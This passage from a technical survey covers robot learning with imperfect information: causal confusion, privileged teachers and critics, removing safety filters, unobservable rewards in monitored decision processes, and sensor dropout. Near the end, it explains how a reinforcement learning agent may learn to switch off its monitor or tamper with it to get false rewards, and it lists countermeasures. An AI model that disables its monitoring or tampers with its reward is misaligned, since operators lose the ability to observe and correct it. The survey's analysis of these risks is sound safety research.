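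*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) introduces Causal-ACT, which learns which parts of the observation to use while it learns the task. It did better than the same type of policy without this step, and better than randomising the scene during training. Its image encoder produces 153,600 numbers, so there are 2 to the power of 153,600 possible sets instead of eight, and the method can't try each one. When the researchers gave the trained policy the complete observation, its success rate was 2%. They suspected that irrelevant data were part of the cause, but also that the policy had had too little training on complete observations.

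Another approach is to check an action's consequences before taking it. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) tested imitators in simulated control tasks with a misleading input, which in one version was the previous action. The usual methods failed, but IMPLANT, which plans ahead at each decision, was much more robust in every environment. A planner for the shuttle would reject "repeat the previous command" at the first station because it would predict that the shuttle stays there.

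The most general remedy is DAgger, in which the imitator drives and the expert labels the situations it gets into with the correct action. On the shuttle, the driver would label the first second at the station "accelerate", and the copying rule would no longer fit the data. Labeling takes a lot of the expert's time. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, each of the other known cases has so far needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work in another case.

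Causal confusion also makes it harder to design a policy that keeps working after it loses a sensor. Without its wheel-speed sensor, the shuttle needs a policy with memory. But *BPP* (2026) reports that adding past observations often makes imitation-learned robot policies worse, because a longer history contains more accidental patterns for them to learn, and that most high-performing policies use only the current observation. *BPP* instead gives the policy a few key moments from the past. That suits a robot that must remember which drawer it has opened, but estimating speed requires closely spaced readings. For the shuttle, it would probably be safer to compute the speed in a separate observer and give the policy only the result.

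### Teachers with privileged information

Privileged inputs speed up learning, but a policy that received them in training would rely almost entirely on them. Designers therefore let them influence training without feeding them to the final policy.

Teacher-student training has two stages. First, reinforcement learning trains a teacher policy that receives the privileged inputs. Then a student that receives only the sensor readings available on the real machine learns to reproduce the teacher's actions. The student usually has a memory, and it can also drive in the simulator while the teacher labels each situation with the action it would take, as in DAgger. The teacher is a network, so labeling takes very little compute.

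The method works if the student can infer whatever the teacher's action depends on. Suppose some shuttles have worn brakes that produce half the normal force, which doubles the stopping distance from 25 m to 50 m. The teacher receives the condition of the brakes, but the real shuttle has no sensor for it. The teacher commands full braking, −2 m/s², from 25 m before the stopping point if the brakes are good, and from 50 m if they are worn. Between those two points, the right command depends on the condition of the brakes, which the student doesn't receive.

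If training minimises the squared difference between the two commands, the student's best choice after a history h is the average of what the teacher does in all the situations that share that history:

student's action = E[teacher's action | h]

remaining error = Var[teacher's action | h]

If both kinds of brakes are equally common and the student uses only its position, it commands −1 between 50 m and 25 m and −2 after that. With good brakes it stops 12.5 m too early, and with worn brakes it overshoots by 12.5 m. The teacher makes neither error. The student's shortfall is called the imitation gap, and neither more data nor a larger network can close it, because the student's inputs don't include the condition of the brakes.

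A speed reading introduces a new problem. In the teacher's own runs, any shuttle still travelling at 10 m/s at the 40 m mark has good brakes, because one with worn brakes would have slowed to 8.9 m/s by then. A student trained on these runs can learn to treat not having braked as evidence that it does not need to brake, which is the inertia problem again. Letting the student drive while the teacher labels the situations it encounters removes the false evidence, but then the student goes back to averaging.

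The student should test whether the brakes are worn. A full braking command lasting half a second, well before the platform, slows the shuttle by 1 m/s with good brakes and by 0.5 m/s with worn ones. The difference is about 3.5 times the noise in a comparison of two wheel-speed readings. The test takes well under a second, but the teacher never performs it because it already receives the brakes' condition as an input, so the student has no example of the test to copy.

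The incentive to test the brakes therefore has to come from the reward. A designer can train the student by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning on the student's own inputs. The designer can also reduce the weight of imitation wherever the student can't predict the teacher's action, so that the reward determines what it learns there. If the student can't test the brakes, it needs a cautious policy that the teacher would never choose, such as always approaching at 7 m/s, which is slow enough for worn brakes.

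### Privileged information for the critic only

An asymmetric actor-critic avoids imitation. The actor is the policy itself and receives only the real sensor readings. The critic is a second network, which estimates how much reward will follow, and training uses it to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In the simplest version, the update to the policy's weights is proportional to

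(return − V(s)) ∇ log π(a | h)

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the policy chooses action a after history h, the return is the total reward that followed, and V(s) is the critic's estimate of that return. If the return exceeds the estimate, the update makes the action more likely. The critic is used only during training, so it can receive the full state s. On the shuttle, it would give a lower estimate for a run with worn brakes, so the policy would not be penalised for the state of the brakes. Since the reward covers the whole run, a brake test that prevents overshooting gains at least as much reward as it loses.

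Many algorithms replace part of the return with the critic's estimate of future rewards. If the critic receives only the state of the plant, its estimate is the same whether or not the policy has just tested the brakes, because the test changes what the policy can infer but not the brakes themselves. As a result, the test gets too little credit. Giving the critic the policy's history as well as the state solves this.

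Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used an asymmetric actor-critic to train a humanoid robot to climb stairs without vision. In simulation, the critic received a height map of a 1 m by 1.5 m area of ground, while the policy received only readings from the robot's internal sensors and a short history. The real robot estimated the height and depth of the steps from its internal sensors and climbed steps up to 30 cm high. This shows that a policy can do without a privileged input, but the researchers also changed other parts of the training, so it is unclear how much the critic contributed.

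Training with a privileged critic does not give the policy the missing information. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez trained a policy for their floating robot this way, and it still succeeded less often than a policy with exact information about the thruster faults.

### Training with a safety filter and then removing it

A policy can come to depend on a safety filter even if the filter is not one of its inputs. Suppose that during training the shuttle's policy proposes to accelerate towards an occupied platform, and the filter brakes instead. No collision follows and the reward is normal. Many algorithms record the proposed action with the outcome of the corrected one, so the policy learns that accelerating there earns a normal reward. Other filters remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses. The policy gets no experience of those actions, so its preferences among them remain arbitrary.

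*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested the consequences in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. The filter computed the risk of a collision in each corridor ahead and blocked the risky ones. The researchers trained one agent without a filter and three with one. Two of the three had an "informed" filter, which also deducted 100 points, the value of a win, for every blocked action. Each agent then played 1,000 games with the filter and 1,000 without. The results are for agents whose rewards encouraged risky play.

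| Training | Wins with the filter | Wins without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 913 | 870 |
| Filter only | 906 | 698 |
| Informed filter, strict | 919 | 776 |
| Informed filter, lenient | 925 | 741 |

The filtered agents had collected more reward throughout training. But when tested without the filter, the agent trained with the plain filter had 302 games without a win, compared with 130 for the agent that had learned from its own crashes. The penalties reduced that number, but not to 130. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the filter penalised actions that might lead to a collision several moves later, which taught the agent less clearly than an actual crash. They concluded that an agent trained with a filter still needs it after training.

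*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports a more favourable result. The agents moved around six small grid worlds, with tasks such as reaching an exit while avoiding robots that were often out of view. In two of the training schemes, the researchers kept the filter active for the first 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of safety violations in 5,000 episodes.

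| Training scheme | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never filtered | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Filter removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Filter removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Filter kept | 0 | 0 |

Removing the filter suddenly showed how much the agents had relied on it. During a gradual removal, the filter still protects the agent most of the time, but occasionally an unsafe action goes through and the agent is penalized. This was enough for the agents to learn to do nearly everything the filter had done for them.

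Even the agents whose filter was abruptly removed did better than those that never had one. This is the opposite of the Snake result, probably for two reasons. First, the grid-world agents kept learning after the filter was removed, while the Snake agents played their test games with fixed policies. Second, the grid worlds were so difficult that unfiltered agents often learned very little, and the filter gave agents early successes to learn from. In one grid world, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without the filter but reached the goal after about 47 steps with it. A machine that leaves the factory with a fixed policy is more like the Snake agents.

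The researchers also gave some agents a state estimator, which lists the states the agent could currently be in. A policy can still act without its filter, but they point out that they could not switch off the estimator in the same way, because the policy takes the list as an input and cannot run without it.

### More evidence on removal

Three other studies tested fixed policies in continuous control tasks. Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (*ShieldNN*, 2020) trained a simulated car to drive along a road with pedestrians standing on it, while a filter corrected its steering. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (*Safety Filtering While Training*, 2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. Before moving on to the humanoid, Yang and colleagues trained a point to reach a goal among obstacles. The drone's filtered training included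 a mild penalty for corrections, while the other two results are for training with the filter alone.

| Task and measure | Trained and tested with the filter | Trained with it, tested without | Trained and tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: runs that hit a pedestrian | 0% | 44% | 8.5% |
| Drone: reward, out of 250 | 214 | 31 | 222 |
| Point: runs that reached the goal | 98.8% | 38.7% | 51.4% |

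In all three, a policy that lost its filter did worse than one trained without it. The drone trained without a filter scored highest because it was free to break the limits, which it did in 83% of its training steps. Together with the Snake games, these results are fairly strong evidence that a policy learns little about safety from a filter alone and can end up worse prepared.

A suitable penalty can change this. Yang and colleagues used a filter that limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle, in proportion to the distance remaining. On the shuttle, with a factor of 0.2 per second, the limit would be 10 m/s at 50 m from an obstacle and 6 m/s at 30 m. If v is the speed the policy proposes, v_safe the speed the filter allows and d the distance, the penalty is

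min(0.2d − v, 0) + exp(−(v − v_safe)²/σ²) − 1

The first term measures how far the proposal exceeds the limit. The sum of the other two approaches −1 as the correction grows, and σ sets how quickly. If the policy proposes 10 m/s at 30 m, the first term is −4 and the other two sum to nearly −1 for a small σ. The policy gets this feedback at every step, even when there is no collision.

When training included both the filter and the penalty, the point reached its goal in 99.0% of tests with the filter and 92.7% without it. Most of that improvement seems to come from the penalty, since a policy trained with only the penalty reached 91.9%. Training with the filter made more difference when the researchers disturbed the motion at random. In tests without the filter, the policy trained with both then succeeded 91.7% of the time, and the one trained with only the penalty 87.6%.

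In the drone experiments, every policy that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained broke the limits once they removed the filter, though larger penalties made this less frequent. With a penalty ten times as large, the drone earned the same average reward, 211, with and without its filter, so reward alone can't show whether a policy still needs the filter.

### Keeping the filter

The simplest response is to always keep the filter running, because its guarantee applies only while it runs and a policy trained with it can learn to work well with it. A policy trained without a filter may keep proposing forbidden actions and being stopped, which makes the machine jerk back and forth. In real drone flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that training with the filter raised the reward by up to 20% compared with adding the filter only after training. The advantage was only 1.5% over a policy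 that had been penalised for breaking the limits.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained through a safety filter, and then operated with the same filter, can still be the best policy that satisfies the constraints. This answers an old objection that a permanent filter must limit performance. In practice, however, a filter may be cruder than the task requires. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a filter can still reduce performance by forcing actions that are safe but poor.

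Robotics work from 2026 makes the safety filter a permanent part of the design. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy's reward contains no safety term. The filter handles safety, and the policy learns to perform as well as it can with the filter active. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and operation, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. Leaving safety to the filter makes training easier, because the policy doesn't have to trade safety against its task, but the reward then gives the policy no direct reason to be safe if the filter fails.

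A permanent filter has other costs:

- **Modelling.** Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write that building the model a filter needs can take considerable effort and expertise. Their tool generates the model automatically for grid worlds, but it still lists every state individually and so handles only small problems.
- **Computing time.** The Snake filter could look 17 steps ahead within a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only where the machine can wait for an answer. The drone's filter made each training step in the main simulation about five times slower.
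- **Side effects.** The filter on the simulated car steered it away from pedestrians and towards the kerb. After training, the car hit the kerb in 30% of runs, compared with 8% for the car trained without the filter.

Learning the filter from data avoids much of the modelling but weakens the guarantee. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that stops a robot arm from spilling an open bag of sweets, a failure that would be very hard to specify by hand. They acknowledge that the filter's assurance is limited to what its model's training data covers. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, describe how a poor learned filter could label every state unsafe and prevent the exploration that would correct it. They therefore start training with the filter off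 and switch it on when its predictions stop improving. This reverses the order Carr and colleagues used and gives the policy some early experience of its own mistakes.

A filter can also fail, and it often relies on the same sensors as the policy. Yang and colleagues left it off their humanoid partly because noisy estimates of the robot's state make a filter hard to run on real hardware. If a machine can run a filter, their results support keeping it and also penalising its corrections during training. A policy trained with both the filter and the penalty scored slightly higher with the filter on than a policy trained with the filter alone. When the filter was removed, its score fell by about 6 percentage points, compared with 60 for the other policy.

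Engineers also need to test the policy with the filter switched off, in simulation if necessary. With the filter on, the four Snake agents won between 906 and 925 games, and nobody could tell from those scores which agents had learned to avoid collisions.

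## Acting when the reward can no longer be observed

A frozen policy, whose weights no longer change, can usually run without a reward. A policy that keeps learning after training uses every reward to adjust its weights, and a planner compares the rewards expected from different actions. If the rewards stop, either one needs a rule for what to use instead.

A few frozen policies also need rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) covers policies that balance several objectives and take the reward accumulated so far as an input. On the shuttle, such a policy might brake more gently if the trip had started roughly. A designer who loses the rewards could substitute estimates from a reward model, a learned function that predicts the reward for each action. But the policy learned to respond to actual outcomes, and the model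 predicts only their average. If an action gives a smooth ride half the time and a rough one otherwise, the model predicts a mediocre ride every time. The paper recommends training the policy on the model's estimates from the start if the designer knows rewards will be missing later.

A frozen policy can get worse because the plant keeps changing. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, simulated a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A policy that kept learning kept raising the pendulum, while copies frozen along the way got worse as friction grew. They argue that a policy should never stop learning if a trustworthy reward is available and the environment is too complex to master in training. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and learns from which suggestions they accept. They concede that a policy with no reward at all has nothing to learn from.

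### Why a missing reward is not zero

The shuttle's reward deducts points for straying from 10 m/s and for harsh braking, so the best possible score is zero. If the equipment that calculates the reward covers only half the track and the software records zero everywhere else, any behaviour in the uncovered half gets a perfect score, including standing still between stations. A policy that keeps learning will then learn to stop there. If the rewards were mostly positive, the same zeros would be lower than the rewards elsewhere, and the shuttle would learn to avoid the uncovered half. In both cases, the policy adapts to the equipment's coverage rather than the task.

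*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a grid of nine cells. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −10 for entering a penalty cell. At each step it could choose to observe its reward, in exchange for a deduction of 0.2. The best policy avoids the penalty cells and never chooses to observe the reward. Several versions of the same algorithm each learned the same behaviour in all 100 runs.

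| Treatment of a missing reward | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Count it as zero | Cross penalty cells unobserved, and pay only to observe the reward at the goal |
| Skip the update | Pay for observation at every step |
| Use the average of rewards observed earlier for the same action in the same cell | Avoid the penalty cells and never pay |

An agent that skips the update when it can't observe the reward learns nothing about how to act unobserved. In a harder grid, where a button turned observation on and off, this agent moved at random whenever observation was off. The agent with stored averages again found the best policy, because it uses the same averages whether observation is on or off, so a penalty observed once also counts on later, unobserved visits.

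### The monitored Markov decision process

Parisi and colleagues built this separation into the mathematics. A monitored Markov decision process has two parts, an environment (E) and a monitor (M), which here means whatever delivers the reward. The state and the action each have a component for both parts:

s = (sᴱ, sᴹ) and a = (aᴱ, aᴹ)

On the shuttle, sᴱ is the position and speed, and sᴹ records whether a supervisor is on duty. The action aᴱ is the acceleration command, and aᴹ is a choice between asking for a score and not asking. The environment always generates a reward rᴱ, which depends only on sᴱ and aᴱ. The monitor then delivers

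r̂ = f(rᴱ, sᴹ, aᴹ)

which is either a number or the symbol ⊥, for "unobserved". The monitor also has a reward of its own, rᴹ, which is often a cost, such as the 0.2 in the grid. The aim is to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ (rᴱ + rᴹ)]

This sum contains the true reward rᴱ, even though the agent receives only r̂. The environment can affect the monitor, for example when the supervisor loses sight of the shuttle in a tunnel, but the monitor does not affect rᴱ.

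Most results also assume a truthful monitor, whose r̂ is always either rᴱ or ⊥. Parisi and colleagues proved that their algorithm with stored averages converges to the best policy in a finite problem if the monitor is truthful, the agent can keep revisiting every state, and every environment reward is observable in some circumstances.

If some reward is never observable, the agent may be unable to find the best policy however long it learns. Researchers call such problems unsolvable, though their definitions differ slightly. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, by Kazemipour and colleagues, calls a problem unsolvable if even one environment reward is permanently hidden. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, by Mohammedalamen and Bowling, calls a problem solvable if a single policy is best for every reward function that fits the possible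 observations. The second definition seems more useful because a hidden reward doesn't always affect which policy is best. For example, if one action is known to earn 0.5 and another has a hidden reward of at most 0.4, the first is better whatever the hidden reward is.

### Assuming the worst

For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the minimax-optimal policy. From the reward functions that fit the possible observations, they pick the one that gives every never-observable reward its lowest possible value, and find the best policy for it.

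Suppose the shuttle can take three routes, and every reward lies between −1 and 1. The main line earns 0.5, a worn siding earns −1, and nobody can ever observe the reward for the third route, a tunnel. The tunnel's reward could be as low as −1, so the minimax-optimal policy is to take the main line.

| True reward of the tunnel | Result of taking the main line instead |
|---|---|
| −1 | Avoids a loss of 1.5 |
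| 0 | Gains 0.5 |
| 1 | Forgoes 0.5 on every trip |

In the last case the shuttle never learns what reward it is missing. Avoiding the tunnel loses no reward on average if the tunnel's reward is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, because its average is then 0. But if an engineer has good reason to think the reward is 1 with 90% probability and −1 otherwise, the average is 0.8. The minimax-optimal policy still rejects the tunnel, because it does not take probabilities into account.

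Being cautious means forgoing more potential reward when the known options are poor. If the main line gave a reward of −0.9, the policy would still choose it over the tunnel, giving up a possible gain of 1.9 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. That choice is hard to defend unless the worst outcome is intolerable.

The protection also depends on the lower limit that the designer sets on the reward. If the only way around the tunnel were a detour that loses 1.5, the policy would go through the tunnel, because the limit assumes a loss of at most 1 there. If the tunnel could actually lose 10, for example through a collision, that choice would be reckless by the policy's own standard. Choosing this limit is probably the most important safety decision in the method, and no algorithm can make it from unobserved rewards.

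### Finding out which rewards are observable

A new agent doesn't know which rewards it will never observe, so it has to explore. Many algorithms explore optimistically, giving untried actions a high estimated value and lowering it when the agent tries them and observes a smaller reward. This method fails when the reward stays hidden, because the estimate is never lowered.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end. To observe what a coin is worth, the agent must first press a button, which incurs a penalty. An optimistic agent gives both coins the same high value, so it keeps collecting the nearer one and never presses the button.

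Their solution separates exploring from collecting rewards. At step t, the agent finds the state-action pair it has tried least often and computes log(t)/N, where N is the number of times it has tried that pair. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, the agent sets out to try that pair, whatever reward it expects. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. Since log(t) grows slowly, exploration gradually becomes rarer. The team tested the method with five kinds of monitor, including one that hid non-zero rewards half the time and one that required a correct sequence of costly actions. It was the only method tested that reached the best policy in nearly all runs with every monitor, but it relied on every reward being observable somewhere.

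Kazemipour and colleagues removed that requirement. Their algorithm estimates average rewards and transition probabilities from experience, then adds a bonus for each uncertain quantity:

value of trying (s, a) = R̄ᴱ + βᴱ/√Nᴱ + R̄ᴹ + βᴹ/√Nᴹ + β/√N

R̄ᴱ and R̄ᴹ are the average observed rewards of the environment and the monitor. Nᴱ counts how often the agent has observed the environment reward for this state and action. Nᴹ counts how often it has tried the monitor action in this monitor state, and N counts how often it has tried the whole combination. The constants β set the size of the bonuses, which shrink as the counts grow.

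If a reward is permanently hidden, Nᴱ stays at zero, so the bonus would attract the agent forever. The algorithm therefore replaces the first two terms with the lowest possible reward whenever Nᴱ is zero. But the agent would then avoid rewards that it could observe with more effort.

A separate process corrects for that. In some episodes, the agent ignores the task and tries to observe rewards it has never observed. Its incentive is an upper estimate of the probability that the next try will reveal the reward, which after N unsuccessful tries works out as

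1 − exp(−β′/N)

where β′ is another constant. With β′ = 3, the estimate is 95% after one try, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards that never appear. (The full incentive has a further bonus for rarely tried combinations.) In the experiments, the number of these episodes grew with the logarithm of the total. With natural logarithms, that would be about 7 of the first 1,000.

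The agent would at first value all three of the shuttle's routes at −1. In the observation episodes, it would learn the rewards of 0.5 and −1, but repeated trips through the tunnel would reveal nothing. From then on, the shuttle would take the main line in its ordinary episodes. By then, however, a real shuttle would have gone through the tunnel many times, even if the tunnel is dangerous. Because the algorithm isn't cautious while it learns, the early episodes should be run in a simulator.

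### Benchmarks and the sample bound

The main test was a grid with a treasure worth 1, a snake that carried a penalty of 10, and several cells that carried the same penalty but whose reward was never observable. The algorithm learned to reach the treasure and avoid the hidden penalties, even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time it was on. Giving the algorithm a correct model of the monitor in advance reduced the steps it needed by 30%. Across 48 benchmarks from the earlier exploration study, the algorithm clearly beat the 2024 method in 43 and matched it in the other five.

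The grid result is weaker evidence for pessimism than it looks. Every hidden cell had the lowest possible reward, so the pessimistic assumption happened to be exactly right. Pessimism would have done worse in a grid with treasure in the hidden cells. The 2024 method also started with random guesses about unseen rewards, and Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that it too would eventually find the minimax-optimal policy if it started with pessimistic ones.

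They also proved the first limit on how long such learning can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy is within ε of minimax-optimal at all but about

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1−γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum episode length, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward. A monitor that works 5% of the time therefore multiplies the bound by 20 compared with one that always works, and the researchers showed that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. With γ = 0.99, the factor (1−γ)⁵ alone contributes 10 billion, so the bound proves that learning succeeds in finite time but can't predict how long it takes in practice. The algorithm also counts visits to each state, which rules out continuous quantities such as the shuttle's speed unless the designer divides them into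 steps.

### Guessing rewards that nobody observed

Real machines encounter too many states to observe a reward in each, so a practical reward model has to generalise. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a neural network as such a model for a simulated robot that waters plants in a room. The reward was 1 for watering a dry plant, -1 for overwatering and -0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The robot observed rewards only in the left half of the room, but it learned to water the plants about equally well in both halves.

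This problem is unsolvable under the formal definitions because no observation rules out the possibility that the plants on the right should stay dry. A minimax-optimal policy would therefore never water them. The network did better because it treated similar plants alike, which was correct in this room.

The researchers then put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one carried a penalty of 1. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, although its input encoded the two differently. It had never observed a reward for watering a cactus, so its network generalized from the closest case it had learned, which was watering ordinary plants.

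As a remedy, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points, then repeatedly drew ten of them and trained the policy on whichever one scored it lowest. The idea is that the models agree about familiar plants and disagree about strange ones, so a strange plant usually gets a low score from at least one of them. With a single reward model, the robot had watered one new type of plant about 4 times per episode, more often than it watered the familiar plants in the monitored half. The policy trained this way watered the new type 81% less, and watered familiar plants in the unmonitored half 16% more.

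This is a better compromise than assuming the worst everywhere, but it depends on the models disagreeing, and all 500 learned from the same observations, so they could all make the same mistake. In this last test the robot could also observe the penalty for watering cacti in the monitored half, so the experiment does not show whether the method would have prevented the original error.

### When the task changes after the observer leaves

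All these methods assume that an absent supervisor would give the same rewards as before. This is reasonable for many tasks. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The spill is undesirable even if the floor dries before the owner returns.

The assumption fails if the observer's presence affects what the machine should do. Suppose the supervisor stands on the platform, so passing at full speed is dangerous only when the supervisor is there. The supervisor's presence is then part of both the environment and the monitor. A designer can add it to sᴱ, but then no reward for the empty platform is ever observable, which makes a solvable problem unsolvable. The method can apply what it learned in observed situations to unobserved ones only if the designer is right that the observer makes no difference.

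Goals can also change later. Behdin and colleagues list shifting priorities, new regulations and updated safety constraints among the reasons a deployed policy needs to keep learning. If the operator lowers the shuttle's target speed from 10 to 8 m/s after the rewards have stopped, the reward model still gives the highest reward to 10 m/s. Pessimism does not help, because it applies only to rewards the agent has never observed, and the agent has observed the reward for 10 m/s many times.

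Even when rewards are visible, a simple average adapts slowly. If 1,000 observations of an action averaged 0.5 and its reward changes to −1, the average takes another 500 observations to reach zero. A designer could give old observations less weight and lower the estimated reward as time passes without a new observation. The policy would become more cautious the longer the observer was away, a form of graceful degradation. The experiments on monitored processes described above all kept the environment's rewards fixed, so they provide no evidence on how well this would work.

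### False rewards and the off switch

A false reward is more dangerous than a missing one, just as a corrupted sensor reading is more dangerous than a visible gap. Suppose the wheel-speed sensor in the shuttle's scoring equipment has drifted and reads 1 m/s too high. The highest score now goes to a true speed of 9 m/s, and a policy that keeps learning will slow to that speed. The monitor never returns ⊥, so the pessimism never takes effect. A frozen policy with its own working sensors would be unaffected.

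Engineers can use parity relations to check a reward calculated from sensor readings, as they would for any other measurement. If the check fails, the simplest response is to stop learning until someone repairs the monitor. A human supervisor's judgement is harder to check unless a second supervisor's judgement is available for comparison.

Random errors in the reward that average zero only slow down learning, but a systematic distortion can change which policy looks best. Limiting every reward to the range from −1 to 1, a common practice in reinforcement learning, is one such distortion. On the shuttle, a collision that should have a reward of −10 would then count the same as a hard stop with a reward of −1.

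The agent may also be able to switch the monitor off. In the grid with the button, the best policy does this on the way to the goal, because the agent loses 0.2 reward per step while the monitor is on. Under the framework, a penalty counts whether or not anyone observes it, so the agent can't escape penalties by switching the monitor off. By design, it can still avoid the loss from observation. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, losing 0.2 per step adds up to a discounted total of 20. An agent with an accurate reward model gains nothing from further observation, so it will switch the monitor off to avoid that loss.

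That is sensible only if the task never changes and the monitor has no other use. A transport operator might need the shuttle's monitor for accident records or to catch faults in the policy. In that case, the designer can remove the penalty for observation, reward the agent for leaving the monitor on, or remove the switch from the agent's available actions.

Tampering that produces false high rewards is a harder problem, because an agent that averages whatever the monitor delivers would learn that tampering increases its reward. The theory excludes this case by assuming a truthful monitor, and none of the algorithms described here checks that assumption. Designers have to prevent such tampering through engineering, for example by calculating the reward on separate hardware that the policy's actions cannot affect.

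## Training policies to work with missing inputs

Designers can prepare a policy for losing a sensor in four ways. They can hide whole sensors at random during training (modality dropout), let an adversary choose which sensor to hide, give the policy a memory of past readings, or train a second network to predict the missing reading. The methods combine easily but differ in what someone has to know about the failure when it happens.

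| Method | What changes in training | What the software must supply when a sensor fails |
|---|---|---|
| Modality dropout | Sensors disappear at random | A mark on each absent reading |
| Memory | The policy carries information forward from earlier steps | The same mark, so that filler values don't corrupt the memory |
| Learned imputation | A second network learns to predict each reading from the others | The name of the failed sensor, so that the prediction replaces the right reading |
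| Adversarial missingness | The most damaging sensor disappears most often | A mark on each absent reading |

### Marking a reading as absent

The usual mark is a mask, an extra input that is 1 if the reading is present and 0 if it is absent. The reading itself becomes zero. On the shuttle, a mask m for the wheel-speed sensor allows the policy to use the rule

v̂ = m (0.95 yᵥ + 0.05 vₚ) + (1 − m) vₚ

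where yᵥ is the wheel speed and vₚ is the speed worked out from the last second of positions. The noise is 0.10 m/s with both sources and 0.42 m/s with positions alone. In this simple case, preparing for the loss costs nothing while the sensor works.

Without the mask, training a policy to handle missing readings makes it much less accurate when every sensor works. Suppose training replaces the wheel speed with zero 10% of the time, and the policy has to use one fixed weighted average. At speeds near 10 m/s, each missing reading causes such a large error that the best average gives the wheel speed a weight of only about 2%. The noise with every sensor working then rises to about 0.41 m/s, four times its level without this training.

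A network can do better than assuming a fixed average, for example by treating a speed reading of exactly zero as missing whenever the position readings are changing. But engineers usually normalise inputs by subtracting the average reading, so zero represents the average speed and a lost sensor behaves like one stuck at that speed.

### Modality dropout on Walker and Cassie

*Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, presented by Peri, Pandit and colleagues from Oregon State University at the 2024 Conference on Robot Learning, reports a broad test of modality dropout. Their policies start with an encoder, which condenses all the inputs into one list of numbers. Each camera has its own small network that turns an image into 512 numbers, and a transformer combines the lists from whichever cameras are working. The transformer accepts any number of lists, so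 the software can leave out a failed camera.

Joint angles and other simple readings needed different treatment. Training became unstable when the researchers gave each of these sensors its own place in the transformer, and on one walking task the best version succeeded in only one of five runs. The researchers therefore combined all the simple readings into one list, added a mask for each sensor and passed the result through a single network.

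During training, the software randomly picks 1 to M − 1 of the M sensors and hides each of those with probability p, so at least one sensor always remains.

The team first tested Walker, a simulated two-legged figure with seven sensors, on walking and running forwards and backwards. Ordinary policies scored 900 to 950 with every sensor working. When the software replaced one sensor's readings with zeros, losing the most important sensor left a score 5 to 20 times lower than losing the least important one. Learned imputation narrowed that gap. The policies trained with dropout kept high average scores on all four tasks.

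In simulated manipulation tasks, the robot had a colour camera and a depth camera on its arm, and another pair with an outside view. The table gives average success rates, with one camera input missing in the last three columns.

| Task | Ordinary policy, nothing missing | New encoder without dropout | Dropout, plus training to reconstruct the missing image | New encoder with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
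| Pick up a cube | 100% | 17% | 72% | 86% |
| Pick up varied objects | 83% | 18% | 62% | 79% |
| Stack cubes | 96% | 15% | 72% | 82% |
| Open a drawer | 81% | 19% | 70% | 79% |
| Open a door | 76% | 28% | 65% | 77% |

The policy therefore needs to be trained without some of its cameras, even if its encoder can accept a missing camera. The policies trained with dropout kept roughly 70 to 80% of normal performance with only one of the four camera inputs left.

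Cassie is a real two-legged robot that walks without cameras. The researchers disabled up to four sensors that measure the angles and speeds of the shin and tarsus joints in its lower legs, then commanded it to walk 2.43 m at 0.25 m/s, which should take 9.7 s.

| Sensors lost | Ordinary policy, with zeros | Policy trained with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 s | 10.1 s |
| Left shin | Fell | 9.3 s |
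| Right shin | Fell | 9.2 s |
| Left tarsus | 12.0 s | 7.8 s |
| Right tarsus | 13.0 s | 8.1 s |
| Both shins | Fell | 8.7 s |
| All four | Fell | 7.7 s |

Cassie was meant to match a commanded speed, so a shorter time is not better. With all four sensors lost, it walked 27% faster than commanded, although the ordinary policy was also 22% too fast with no sensors lost. Each entry averages only two trials, so differences of a second or two mean little, but the difference between walking and falling is much more convincing. The policy trained with dropout also turned a full circle in 25 to 27 s in every condition, against a target of 24 s.

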